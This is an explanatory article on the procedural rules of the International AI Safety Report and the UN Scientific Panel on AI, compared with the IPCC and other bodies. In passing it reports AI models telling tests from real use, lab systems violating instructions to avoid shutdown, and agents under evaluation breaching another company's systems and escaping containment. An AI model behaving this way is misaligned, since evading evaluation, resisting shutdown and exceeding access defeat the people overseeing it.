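# Procedural principles for consensus-based AI safety assessments: openness, transparency, inclusivity and evidence-based evaluation

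## What a consensus-based assessment of AI risk is, and who runs one

A scientific assessment is a joint judgement by a group of experts of what existing research shows on a question, written for people who have to make decisions about it. The experts gather and weigh published work rather than running new experiments, and set down in one text what researchers know, where they disagree and what nobody has found out yet. Governments have relied on such assessments for climate change and the ozone layer since around 1990, and since 2023 they have commissioned them on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Two international efforts now assess these risks: the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which began at a British summit, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which the UN General Assembly set up.

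An assessment is consensus-based when the members of the body conducting it agree enough to publish a single text together. Each body decides how much agreement is enough, and this can fall well short of unanimity on every sentence. For example, the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) affirmed "broad" agreement with their preliminary report and stated that nobody had to endorse every point in it.

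Unlike a research paper, which reports what one team found, an assessment evaluates existing findings. For example, the UN Panel's preliminary report cites a measurement according to which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can finish doubles every four to seven months. The assessors have to ask whether the trend holds outside software, whether other teams get the same number, and what a minister may safely conclude from it.

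A safety test is narrower than an assessment. Testers examine one model, often just before its release, to find out whether it can do a particular dangerous thing. According to the latest edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because such tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These findings may not hold for the models' successors. Assessors collect such findings and also judge the tests themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers can miss a dangerous capability.

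In an expert survey, each participant answers alone, without having to defend the answer to anyone, and the organisers publish the spread of answers. Assessors may use forecasts and surveys as one input (the 2026 Safety Report draws on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies), but they then have to agree on a common wording. Policy advisers also recommend what to do. The UN convened a group of policy advisers, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, in 2023, and a year later that group proposed that the UN create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the Panel's *FAQ*, the advisory body gave policy advice for a limited time, whereas the Panel assesses evidence every year and does not prescribe policy.

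### The Safety Report

The Safety Report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty nations agreed there to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the work. On 1 February 2024, the UK government published the document that governs the process, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), subtitled "principles and procedures" (the 2024 rules).

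The rules required two publications, one in the second quarter of 2024 and one in the fourth. The interim report came out on time in May 2024 and was presented at the AI Seoul Summit. The full edition came out on 29 January 2025, about a month late but in time for the next summit, in Paris. The International AI Safety Report (2026), the second full edition, came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India.

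That second edition is deliberately narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. They wanted to focus on areas of high uncertainty and to complement the UN Panel, which has a broader scope.

The series still has no permanent home, and the UK agreed with the participating countries to supply the secretariat until they find one. For the 2026 edition, staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shared the job with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

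### Roles under the 2024 rules

More than half of the 33 numbered paragraphs in the 2024 rules deal with who does what. The Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report and the final say on its scope, writers and content, including the wording of the final version. He appoints a writing group from a range of backgrounds and fields, and senior advisers who give the writers direction and support. The secretariat publishes the names of the contributors, who share the credit.

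Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each nation present at the Bletchley summit nominates a representative, and the UN nominates one more. The Panel must meet at least twice while each report is being produced, with the Chair presiding. Its members comment on drafts as advisers but do not approve the report. If they cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects may have a dissent note printed in the report.

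The secretariat recruits writers, convenes the Expert Advisory Panel and keeps the work on schedule. It also advises the Chair on who should be in the writing group, collates the Panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises on how to make the text suitable for a policy audience. Most of these tasks involve government employees closely in preparing the text. The UK government states that neither industry nor any government influenced the content of the 2025 edition. The rules support that claim only to the extent that they leave the decision on each of these matters to the Chair.

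The organisation has grown since. The 2026 edition had more than 30 writers and 24 senior advisers. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers, with chapter leads and "core writers" below them. External specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The 2024 rules contain nothing about reviewers from companies or civil society. The Expert Advisory Panel has also changed. Bengio and colleagues list nominees from the European Union, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, which do not include the United States.

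### The nine principles and the four labels

Paragraphs 3 to 11 of the 2024 rules each set out one principle. The process should be open and publicly known, subject to government confidentiality and security classification (paragraph 3). Reports should aim to cover all the capabilities and risks of the systems in scope (4), and the process should include experts with a breadth of views and, "where relevant", a diversity of backgrounds (5). The writers should consider scientific, technical and socio-economic evidence and evaluate it impartially (6). They should disclose their sources and contributors' interests (7). They should make clear where experts agree, and where and why the wider expert community disagrees (8). Because the field moves fast, some sources will not have been peer reviewed (checked by other specialists before journal publication), but the writers should cite only high-quality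 sources (9) and acknowledge the limits of the evidence (10). Reports will be neutral on policy and make no policy recommendations (11).

Eight of the nine principles set out what reports or their makers "should" do, while the ninth, on policy neutrality, uses "will". The drafters also left the hardest terms undefined. Paragraph 9 contains no test for a high-quality source, and paragraph 7 does not specify which interests a contributor must declare or in what form.

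On the web page that accompanies the rules, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), officials boil the document down to four labels: openness of process, transparency, inclusivity of diverse expertise, and evidence-based evaluation. They do not match the labels to paragraphs. Going by the wording, the match looks like this:

| Label | Principles | Procedures that carry it out |
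|---|---|---|
| Openness of process | 3 | 24 and 33: drafts go to the Expert Advisory Panel, though not to the public |
| Transparency | 7 | 20: publication of contributors' names; 33: dissent notes |
| Inclusivity of diverse expertise | 5 | 18 and 19: choice of writers and senior advisers; 22 to 25: Expert Advisory Panel |
| Evidence-based evaluation | 4, 6, 8, 9, 10 | None |
| No label | 11 (policy neutrality) | None |

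Some placements are debatable. Paragraph 4 is about coverage and fits only loosely under evidence, and paragraph 8, on disagreement among experts, could go under transparency. Moving them would not change the general pattern. More than half of the principles concern evidence, yet no procedure sets out how writers should search for it, grade it or settle disputes about its quality. Only one principle concerns inclusivity, but inclusivity has the most procedures. In effect, the drafters regulated who takes part and trusted the participants to handle the evidence well. That is reasonable if the participants are well chosen, but it is hard for an outsider to verify that they handled the evidence well.

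The drafters also expected to revise the rules. Under paragraph 14, the rules should be reviewed and updated before any further reports, and under paragraph 15, the rules on roles and disputes (paragraphs 16 to 33) apply only to the first two publications, in May 2024 and January 2025. The UK government's update log lists no such revision, only the original publication and a change on 4 July 2025 to the list of Expert Advisory Panel members. On the same page, the government presents the unaltered 2024 document as the basis for the second edition as well. The Safety Report has since moved to its own website, and a revision published there would not appear in the government's log.

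On the government's record, the nine principles apply to the 2026 edition, but the paragraphs that give the Chair his powers and members their right to a dissent note have, read literally, expired. Practice has mostly carried on as before. However, paragraph 17 gives the Chair alone the final say on content, while Bengio and colleagues write that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion" under his leadership and that he keeps ultimate responsibility. The two wordings may well describe the same working relationship, but the difference could matter to a writer who disagreed with the Chair.

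### The UN Panel

The second body has a broader mandate and far fewer rules. In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating a scientific panel on AI. They created the panel on 26 August 2025 through General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The four-page resolution also creates the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties.

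Under the resolution, the UN Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The Panel presents an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report to the Dialogue on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may add thematic briefs as needed. The co-chairs report to the General Assembly in an interactive session up to twice a year. The Panel's mandate excludes military AI. The General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the arrangement continues.

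In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members, whom the Secretary-General had recommended from more than 2,600 applicants, despite American objections that the Inquirer reported. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. They then had about three months to prepare a preliminary report. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, released the report on 1 July and presented it to governments in Geneva the following week. The first comprehensive report should follow in 2027, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the members' first thematic brief, which they issued in September as an advance unedited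 version. The brief deals with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

A UN office for digital technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies. The secretariat supports the UN Panel's members but does not direct their scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. The people who help with drafting are administratively under the United Nations University but answer to the Panel on matters of substance.

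The resolution has no counterpart to the 2024 rules. It lists guiding principles (independence, scientific credibility and rigour, multidisciplinarity, inclusive participation) and obliges members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it contains no procedure for choosing evidence, reviewing drafts or handling disagreement. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke attributes this to the negotiations, in which governments could not agree on a fuller set of operating principles and settled for a vague text. Oweke had some part in those negotiations, having represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to draw up the procedures as well as administer them.

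The two bodies are also less separate than their origins suggest. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both members of the UN Panel, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the preliminary UN report cites that edition among its sources. The members of both bodies also use the term "evidence dilemma" for the policymaker's choice between acting early, which risks useless or harmful measures, and waiting for proof, which risks harm. This overlap isn't improper, since the number of leading specialists is limited, but it makes agreement between the two bodies somewhat weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

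### The climate panel

The usual model for both is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Its members are 195 governments. In plenary meetings, they set the rules, agree on the outline of each report and nominate experts, and an elected bureau selects the authors. The authors are unpaid. They assess the literature in three working groups (on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to limit warming) and revise their chapters after review by other experts and by governments. Each report opens with a summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line, with authors present to keep it consistent with the chapters. A full cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke observes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Neither AI body gives governments comparable power over its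 text, so the IPCC's experience transfers well on some points, such as review, and less well on others.

### Why readers who cannot check the findings look at procedure

Most of the people these assessments are meant for cannot judge the technical content themselves. The members of the UN Panel write that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable AI models, and their preliminary report has 386 numbered references. An official in a finance ministry will not work through those references, but she can find out who wrote the report, who paid for it, who objected, and what happened to the objections. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) judge the UN Panel in this way in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argue that the Panel's value comes from its independence, and that its first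 report leaves open how its members understand, secure and demonstrate that independence.

A well-run committee can still reach a wrong conclusion, even when a lone crank has the right one. The best-known reason for taking procedure seriously anyway comes from the philosopher Helen Longino. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she argues that scientists connect data to hypotheses through background assumptions, many of which they do not notice. For example, one finding in the preliminary UN report is that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A researcher who assumes that laboratory behaviour carries over to ordinary use will read this as a warning, while a colleague who assumes that the set-up provoked the behaviour will read it as an artefact. They need criticism from people who do not share their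 assumptions, because re-examining the same result will not settle the disagreement. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities, and a community is more objective the better it lets such criticism work.

She names four conditions. Critics must have recognised *venues* where they get a hearing alongside the original research. There must be *uptake*, meaning that over time people change their claims in response to criticism rather than merely tolerating it. Both sides must be able to appeal to *public standards*, so that a critic can show why a claim fails. Finally, there must be *tempered equality* of intellectual authority, meaning that the community settles disputes by argument rather than by rank or political power, though it may still give more weight to people with a record of competence.

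Of the four conditions, the 2024 rules best meet the one on venues, at least for insiders, who get two meetings and a near-final draft. They do less to ensure uptake. The secretariat collates comments, and the 2026 edition incorporated feedback "where appropriate", but no rule obliges anyone to explain why a comment had no effect. The public standards are adjectives such as "high-quality" and "impartial", which a critic can cite but would struggle to apply. Tempered equality is hard to assess because paragraph 5 demands a breadth of views while paragraph 17 lets one person settle every question, so whether argument outweighs rank depends on how that person behaves. For the UN Panel, the resolution alone establishes very little about any of the four conditions.

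Longino wrote about scientific communities that argue for decades, but a panel with a three-month deadline can hold all the prescribed meetings without anybody raising the criticism that matters. If every member shares a mistaken assumption, all four conditions can look satisfied and the panel can still adopt the mistake. Longino would answer that this is a reason to make the membership more varied. It is also a reason for readers to treat good procedure as one piece of evidence about a finding and not as a guarantee.

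A second line of research starts from the people who use science. In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues studied efforts to apply science to environmental and development policy and asked why decision-makers used some of it and ignored the rest. They proposed that scientific information tends to have influence when its audience sees it as salient, credible and legitimate. *Salient* information is relevant to the decisions the audience faces. *Credible* information has scientifically adequate evidence and arguments. Information is *legitimate* when its producers are seen to have respected the differing values and beliefs of those concerned and treated opposing views and interests without bias. Measures to strengthen one of these qualities often weaken another.

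The rules of the AI bodies involve several such trade-offs. Having government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel makes the Safety Report more legitimate to those governments, but may lead scientists to suspect that its wording was softened. The secretariat's advice on adapting the text for policymakers increases the report's salience but carries a similar risk. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to have a link to the UN Panel, for administrative and governance guidance, and that richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the developing countries had a valid concern about legitimacy, and the richer countries had a valid concern about credibility.

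Longino's conditions concern when a community's claims deserve belief, whereas Cash and colleagues' triad concerns when an audience will act on them. That depends on how the process looks from outside. A government may find an assessment relevant, competent and fair even though its main finding is wrong. If it finds the process unfair, it will probably not use the report, even if every sentence in it is right.

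## Openness: who can see the process and take part in it

Governments and researchers who had no part in an assessment need to know how the assessors worked before they can judge whether it was fair. Openness is the degree to which these outsiders can learn about the process, watch it and take part in it. Transparency is the degree to which readers can check the sources, methods, funding and interests behind a finding. A body can do well on transparency and badly on openness. Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed their sources in their preliminary report, but they wrote it largely among themselves and, as the panel explains on the closing pages, left "wider consultation with external experts" for later. A committee could also be open but not transparent if it held public hearings and then published a conclusion without citing any sources.

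Openness comes in degrees. If a body publishes its rules, people can notice when it breaks them. If it names its contributors, people can ask who is missing. An open call for comment lets outsiders point out errors while the authors can still correct them, and publishing the comments with the authors' replies lets others check whether the authors took them seriously. Open meetings let outsiders watch the members argue. Each step leaves the body with less control than the one before, but bodies do not always take the steps in this order.

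| Degree of openness | Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Yes, though some paragraphs have expired | Founding resolution; no working methods evident in July 2026 | Yes |
| Published names | Writers, advisers, reviewers | Members, secretariat staff | Authors, review editors, reviewers |
| Open call for comment | None known | None known | Yes, for anyone who declares relevant expertise |
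| Published comments and replies | None known | None known | Yes, once the report is final |
| Open meetings | None known | None known | Accredited observers at plenaries; author meetings closed |

### The Safety Report's reviewers

For the 2026 edition, the writers first took comments from outside specialists. They then took comments on a consolidated draft from the Expert Advisory Panel (which gave "technical feedback only"), the senior advisers, industry and civil society. The writing team, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair reviewed the comments and decided which to use. Bengio and colleagues thank 18 companies, about 30 civil society organisations and about 70 individual "informal reviewers" by name.

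Not all of the many reviewers were outsiders. At least five of the civil society organisations on the reviewer list, including SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, also employed someone on the writing team. This overlap is not suspicious in such a small field, but it means there were fewer independent readers than the list suggests.

Bengio and colleagues describe the review without mentioning any published comments or replies. A reader can learn that Meta, which has released open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify), reviewed a draft with a section on such models, but not whether Meta asked for changes to that section or how the writers answered. The UK government's assurance that industry had no influence on the 2025 edition is just as hard to check. If the writers did turn down every self-serving suggestion, publishing the exchange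 would be the easiest way to prove it.

The first cycle had no mechanism "to receive and consider views from the public", which *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) counts among the limits of the process. Bengio writes that the team narrowed the scope of the second edition after "extensive consultation", but does not say whom it consulted. Taking part still seems to depend on knowing the right people. Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, two of the 2024 paper's 24 authors, belong to the writing group of the 2026 edition.

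### Who wrote the 2024 rules

Accounts differ on who set the rules. On its page for the 2025 edition, the UK government describes them as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". According to Pouget and colleagues, the UK government "unilaterally established" the procedures and gave the Chair full editorial control.

Both accounts could be accurate if British officials wrote the text and the Chair and the nominees then accepted it. The wording of the rules makes this fairly likely. Under paragraph 28, the secretariat, which the UK supplied, "will lead the formation" of the Expert Advisory Panel. The future tense suggests that the drafters wrote the rules before the panel existed, or at least before it was complete, in which case its members can hardly have negotiated them. They could still have commented on a draft or approved the rules afterwards. The document does not record when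 anyone agreed to it, whether there were earlier versions, or whether anybody objected.

This matters most for the Chair's final say over content. A nominee who helped to negotiate that power has less reason to complain when the Chair overrules her. If she first saw it in a finished document, she may reasonably feel that she was never a full participant. A published draft and a list of the changes nominees asked for would have shown whether they helped to negotiate it.

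The UN handled this stage more openly. Its website links to earlier versions of the resolution that created the UN Panel, so anyone can follow how the terms changed during the negotiations. For example, a July 2025 draft (UN General Assembly, 2025) already includes the twice-yearly session with the co-chairs "to hear views" from governments.

### The UN Panel's working methods

The openness of those negotiations did not extend to the UN Panel's own procedures. As Oweke points out, the resolution did not set out how members should define their rules. The European Union gave more instructions to a comparable group, the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act. Under *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), the secretariat proposes that panel's rules and must agree to them, and the panel adopts them by simple majority. The rules must cover how members carry out their tasks and how they vote,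 and the panel must review them at least every two years. The secretariat's veto reduces the EU panel's independence, and the UN Panel has no such constraint. But outsiders at least know that the EU panel must have rules and what those rules must cover.

The UN Panel's members had probably not published any working methods by the time they issued their first report. On 1 July 2026, the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had pages for the report, the members, a timeline, frequently asked questions and resources, but none called working methods or rules of procedure. Such a document might have been among the resources. But a week later, Tucker and colleagues urged the members to publish how they assess evidence, choose priorities and make decisions when they disagree, which suggests that they had not seen one.

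The UN Panel is more open about who takes part. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists all 40 members and their backgrounds, and the preliminary report lists the secretariat's staff, including the communications team and nine rapporteurs from UN agencies. Rapporteurs normally take notes, so some record of the discussions probably exists, and it would take little work to turn it into the meeting summaries that Tucker and colleagues want.

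An outsider who wants to contribute has little to go on. On how to engage with its work, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeats the resolution, under which members "may also consult informally with external experts", and promises further information on the website. After the first thematic brief in September, the Secretary-General encouraged experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage further, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. These experts know a great deal that the members need, but many work for the companies under assessment. If they talk to the members informally and nobody publishes what they said, the companies will have better access than a university researcher in Nairobi, who will have no way to answer them. The brief's label, "advance unedited version", means only that the text has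 not yet been formally edited, so it does not invite comments.

The members had three months to produce their first report and could hardly have organised a public review in that time, so postponing the procedures was defensible. That justification is getting weaker; the members must present their findings at every session of the Global Dialogue, and the next is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Companies, researchers and civil society can respond at the Dialogue, but only after the text is finished.

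### Open review at the IPCC

The IPCC has the most developed system for outside comment. Its procedures provide for two rounds of expert review. Experts comment on the first draft, then experts and governments comment on a revised draft. Governments comment again on the summary for policymakers before they approve it. Anyone can register as an expert reviewer by filling in a form about their relevant expertise, and the IPCC largely trusts what they declare.

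IPCC reviewers tie each comment to a page and line of the draft, and the authors have to respond in writing. Each chapter also has review editors, scientists who did not write it, to check that the authors have properly considered the substantive comments. When the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies. In the sixth assessment cycle, which ended in 2023, the three working groups received almost 200,000 comments on their main reports. The physical science report received 78,007, more than 330 for each of its 234 authors, and the other two received 62,418 and 59,212. Many replies are very short, such as "noted", or "rejected" with a reason.

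Authors can comply with a duty to reply and still ignore the criticism. The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts made the badly mistaken claim that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had queried the passage in draft. The InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, examined the IPCC's procedures in *Climate Change Assessments* (2010). It concluded that the authors had not considered these comments carefully enough and that the review editors had not made them do so. It recommended that authors answer the most important criticisms in detail and spend less time on the rest. In Longino's terms, the IPCC had provided a venue for criticism but had not ensured uptake. The published record still allowed outsiders to trace who had raised the problem and what the authors had replied, which nobody could do for a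 mistake in the Safety Report.

Open registration also makes leaks hard to prevent. In December 2012, Alec Rawls, a blogger who had signed up as a reviewer, posted the confidential draft of the next physical science report because he believed one sentence conceded a larger role for the sun in global warming. A lead author of the chapter publicly rejected this reading, and the report was finished on schedule the following September. A leaked draft on AI and biological weapons might do more harm, so an open review of an AI assessment should probably leave out a few passages.

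### The case for closed deliberation

The IPCC does not let the public watch its authors argue over a draft. The usual defence of closed meetings is that people think better in them. In private, a scientist can admit that a colleague has changed her mind without losing face, and she can criticise a company or government she depends on. Oweke notes that four of the UN Panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. They might speak differently if their employers were listening.

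Maria Ressa said a little about such discussions when she and Bengio presented the preliminary report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, she said that the members had never worked together before, wrote the text in about a month and a half, and found differences between nations easier to handle than she had expected. She also said that the most contested findings took the most evidence and "the most negotiation", and that members would "build toward the center". The privacy may well have helped them agree so quickly, but readers cannot tell whether a finding is worded cautiously because the evidence is thin or because two members refused to accept stronger wording.

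The best evidence on how people behave when they know that others will read their words comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States. For years its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members did not know that the staff kept the transcripts. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve admitted this and decided to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Researchers could then compare what members said before and after they knew about the transcripts. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to disagree openly with the chairman's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) found that less experienced members came better prepared, with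 more figures and a wider range of topics, but engaged less in debate with one another. Hansen and his colleagues judged the gain in preparation to be somewhat larger than the loss in debate.

The argument for closed meetings therefore has some support, but the committee differed from a scientific panel in important ways. Its members had to set an interest rate on the day of the meeting, markets reacted closely to what they said, and their remarks were recorded verbatim under their names. A few silent observers would quite possibly inhibit people less than such a record.

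The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, admits observers to its working groups, which meet for about a week to decide how strong the evidence is that a substance causes cancer. Scientists with relevant credentials can ask to observe, including on behalf of companies, and IARC tries to balance the interests they represent. Observers may speak if the chair lets them, but they do not draft or vote, and they must not lobby the members. In March 2015, an observer for Monsanto, which sold the weedkiller glyphosate, attended the meeting where the working group classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". His presence did not stop the scientists from reaching a conclusion unwelcome to Monsanto, though one meeting can't show that nobody held back.

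The presence of observers also did not prevent a dispute over the glyphosate assessment. In 2017, Reuters compared a draft with the published version and reported that someone had removed or replaced several statements that animal studies had found no link to cancer. IARC answered that the changes came out of the group's scientific discussion and mostly concerned a review article that had a Monsanto scientist among its authors and that the group did not consider an adequate basis for judgement. It would not release the drafts or say who had made the edits. In this dispute, a published list of changes with reasons would have been more useful to the public than having observers at the meeting.

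American law takes a more practical approach. When the National Academies advise the federal government, their committees must normally gather evidence from outsiders in public, but may deliberate in private. After a closed meeting, they must publish a short summary that lists who was present and which topics they discussed. Both AI bodies could adopt this division without much trouble. Tucker and colleagues also ask for records of deliberation. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that such records should leave out who said what, at least for some years. That experience is not a reason to withhold summaries, the evidence that outsiders submit, or replies to their comments.

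### A secret finding behind a public conclusion

Under paragraph 3 of the 2024 rules, the process is open "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". The rules do not specify who decides when this exception applies, or whether the report must disclose its use. The exception covers only government secrets, so it does not apply to a company's unpublished test results, even though companies hold much of the best evidence on the newest models.

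Suppose a government institute that tests unreleased models, as the UK AI Security Institute does, finds that one of them can correct the mistake that has kept amateurs from producing a dangerous virus. The government classifies the result because anyone who read it would learn what the mistake was. Meanwhile, the Safety Report's writers are drafting a sentence on whether AI can help novices make biological weapons, and the classified result is the strongest evidence on that question. Paragraph 3 allows them to keep part of the process confidential, but paragraph 7, on transparency about sources, contains no such exception. Pouget and colleagues note that the process had no mechanism for taking in classified or proprietary data.

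The writers could ignore the result, but their text would then understate the danger while complying with the rules, and a few officials would know it. They could also state the conclusion without a source, but readers would then have to trust one government on a matter in which it has its own interests. Governments that already suspect the report of being a British project would have good reason not to.

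It is better to look for public evidence that points in the same direction. For example, the 2026 edition describes safeguards that companies added because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. Any reader can check that the companies took these precautions, but this evidence supports a weaker claim, because failing to rule out such help is not the same as showing it.

If the public evidence is too weak, a small group of writers could inspect the secret result. This works within one country, but each country grants its own security clearances. The UK is unlikely to clear nominees from all 29 countries on the Expert Advisory Panel, which include China. The experts whose agreement would do most to persuade sceptical governments are therefore the least likely to see the evidence. The problem is worse for the UN Panel, whose members come from 37 countries.

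The writers can still disclose that secret evidence exists without revealing it. They can mark the sentence as resting partly on unpublished evidence, name the institute that holds it, state how many of them have examined it and whether they agreed, and express less confidence than they would if everyone could check it. These steps are consistent with paragraph 10, which requires them to acknowledge the limits of their evidence. An advisory panel member who objects to a conclusion she cannot verify should be able to have her objection printed next to it. No main finding should depend on the secret result alone, because a government that doubted the result could not check it.

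## Transparency: sources, methods, funding and personal interests

Under paragraph 7 of the 2024 rules, reports should be "transparent about the sources used and the interests of those contributing". The paragraph does not mention method, but readers need all three to check an assessment. They need the source of each claim, so that they can look up who measured what. They also need the method behind each judgement, meaning the steps by which the assessors got from many sources to one conclusion, and each author's interests, meaning the jobs, funding, shares and ties that could bias that author.

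Disclosing sources is fairly easy, but mistakes happen. The executive summary of the preliminary report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no reference numbers. An official who reads there that AI may have cut the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% must search the main text for the evidence. The reference list includes at least seven works twice under different numbers, and it gives the same web address for two different papers on language technology in African healthcare. A team with three months to write will make such mistakes, and they are easy to correct once somebody reports them.

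Readers have much more trouble tracing judgements. The UN Panel gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk a prominent place and treated the everyday harms of existing systems more briefly. Tucker and colleagues note that these priorities match the research agendas of some of the best-known members, though they do not doubt anyone's integrity. Without an account of how the members ranked topics, readers cannot tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the choice of members. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the British representative had already urged them to agree on and publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. IPCC authors have had guidance since 2010 to give a "traceable account"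 of how they weighed the evidence behind each key finding, so that critics can identify the step they reject.

### How other bodies handle interests

For interests, both AI bodies could copy from several older or stricter models.

| Body | What members declare | Who reviews it | What the public sees | When a member must step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Current professional, financial and other interests that could impair objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage | For authors, the leadership of their working group; for the leadership, a standing committee | Normally nothing | When nobody can resolve the conflict, with a narrow exception |
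| World Health Organization (WHO) | Jobs, consulting, research money, investments, patents and public positions, mostly over the past four years | WHO staff | For many groups, names and biographies before the meeting; relevant interests in the report | From part or all of the work, depending on the interest |
| European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Employment, consultancies, shares and research funding in the drug industry | EMA staff | Each expert's declaration, in an online database | From discussion of the products concerned; current industry employees cannot be committee members |
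| EU AI Act scientific panel | Each expert draws up a declaration of interests | The European Commission's AI Office | Each declaration | Anyone who is not independent of AI providers cannot join; the AI Office manages other conflicts |

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011. The InterAcademy Council had recommended one in its 2010 review, after newspapers accused the IPCC's chair of profiting from his work for companies. Auditors found that he had not. Under the policy, a strong opinion is not a conflict of interest unless the person stands to gain from it. The exception in the table is worth copying. The IPCC may keep an author who has a conflict if the report needs a contribution that only that person can make, the IPCC can manage the conflict, and it publicly discloses the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author.

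Keeping declarations confidential protects people's privacy and probably makes recruitment easier, but it can fuel suspicion later, as it did for WHO after the 2009 influenza pandemic. In *WHO and the Pandemic Flu "Conspiracies"* (2010), Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported that scientists who had helped to write WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from it. WHO had not published these ties, and it had also withheld the names of the committee members who advised it on declaring a pandemic. In 2011, a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy. By then, people had suspected for more than a year that drug companies had engineered the alarm.

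Disclosing an interest does not resolve the conflict it creates. In 2011, the IPCC opened a press release on renewable energy with a scenario in which renewables met close to 80% of the world's energy needs by mid-century. A Greenpeace employee had led the study behind that scenario and was also a lead author of the IPCC chapter that assessed it. His affiliation was public, but he had still helped to assess his own work, which a simple rule could have prevented. Members of the UN Panel face the same problem, since their reference list includes a paper on children's rights and generative AI by one of them, Sonia Livingstone. Leading experts can hardly avoid citing their own work, but they can have a colleague assess it.

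Of the four bodies, the EU's scientific panel works on the subject closest to that of the Safety Report. Its members affect companies more directly, which helps to explain why its rules are stricter. They contributed to the questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models broke out of containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, and an OpenAI employee could not credibly have done the same.

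### The Safety Report's contributors

The 2024 rules have no equivalent for any column in the table. Contributors' names are public, but the UK government did not assign anyone to collect declarations, review them or decide when a contributor should step back from a topic.

The Safety Report gives its contributors' affiliations, but no individual declarations of interests are known to accompany any edition. In the 2026 edition, Bengio lists the Université de Montréal, Mila and LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. An update that the UK government published in November 2025 lists one lead writer, Carina Prunkl, under Inria, a French public research institute, and the other, Stephen Clare, as "Independent".

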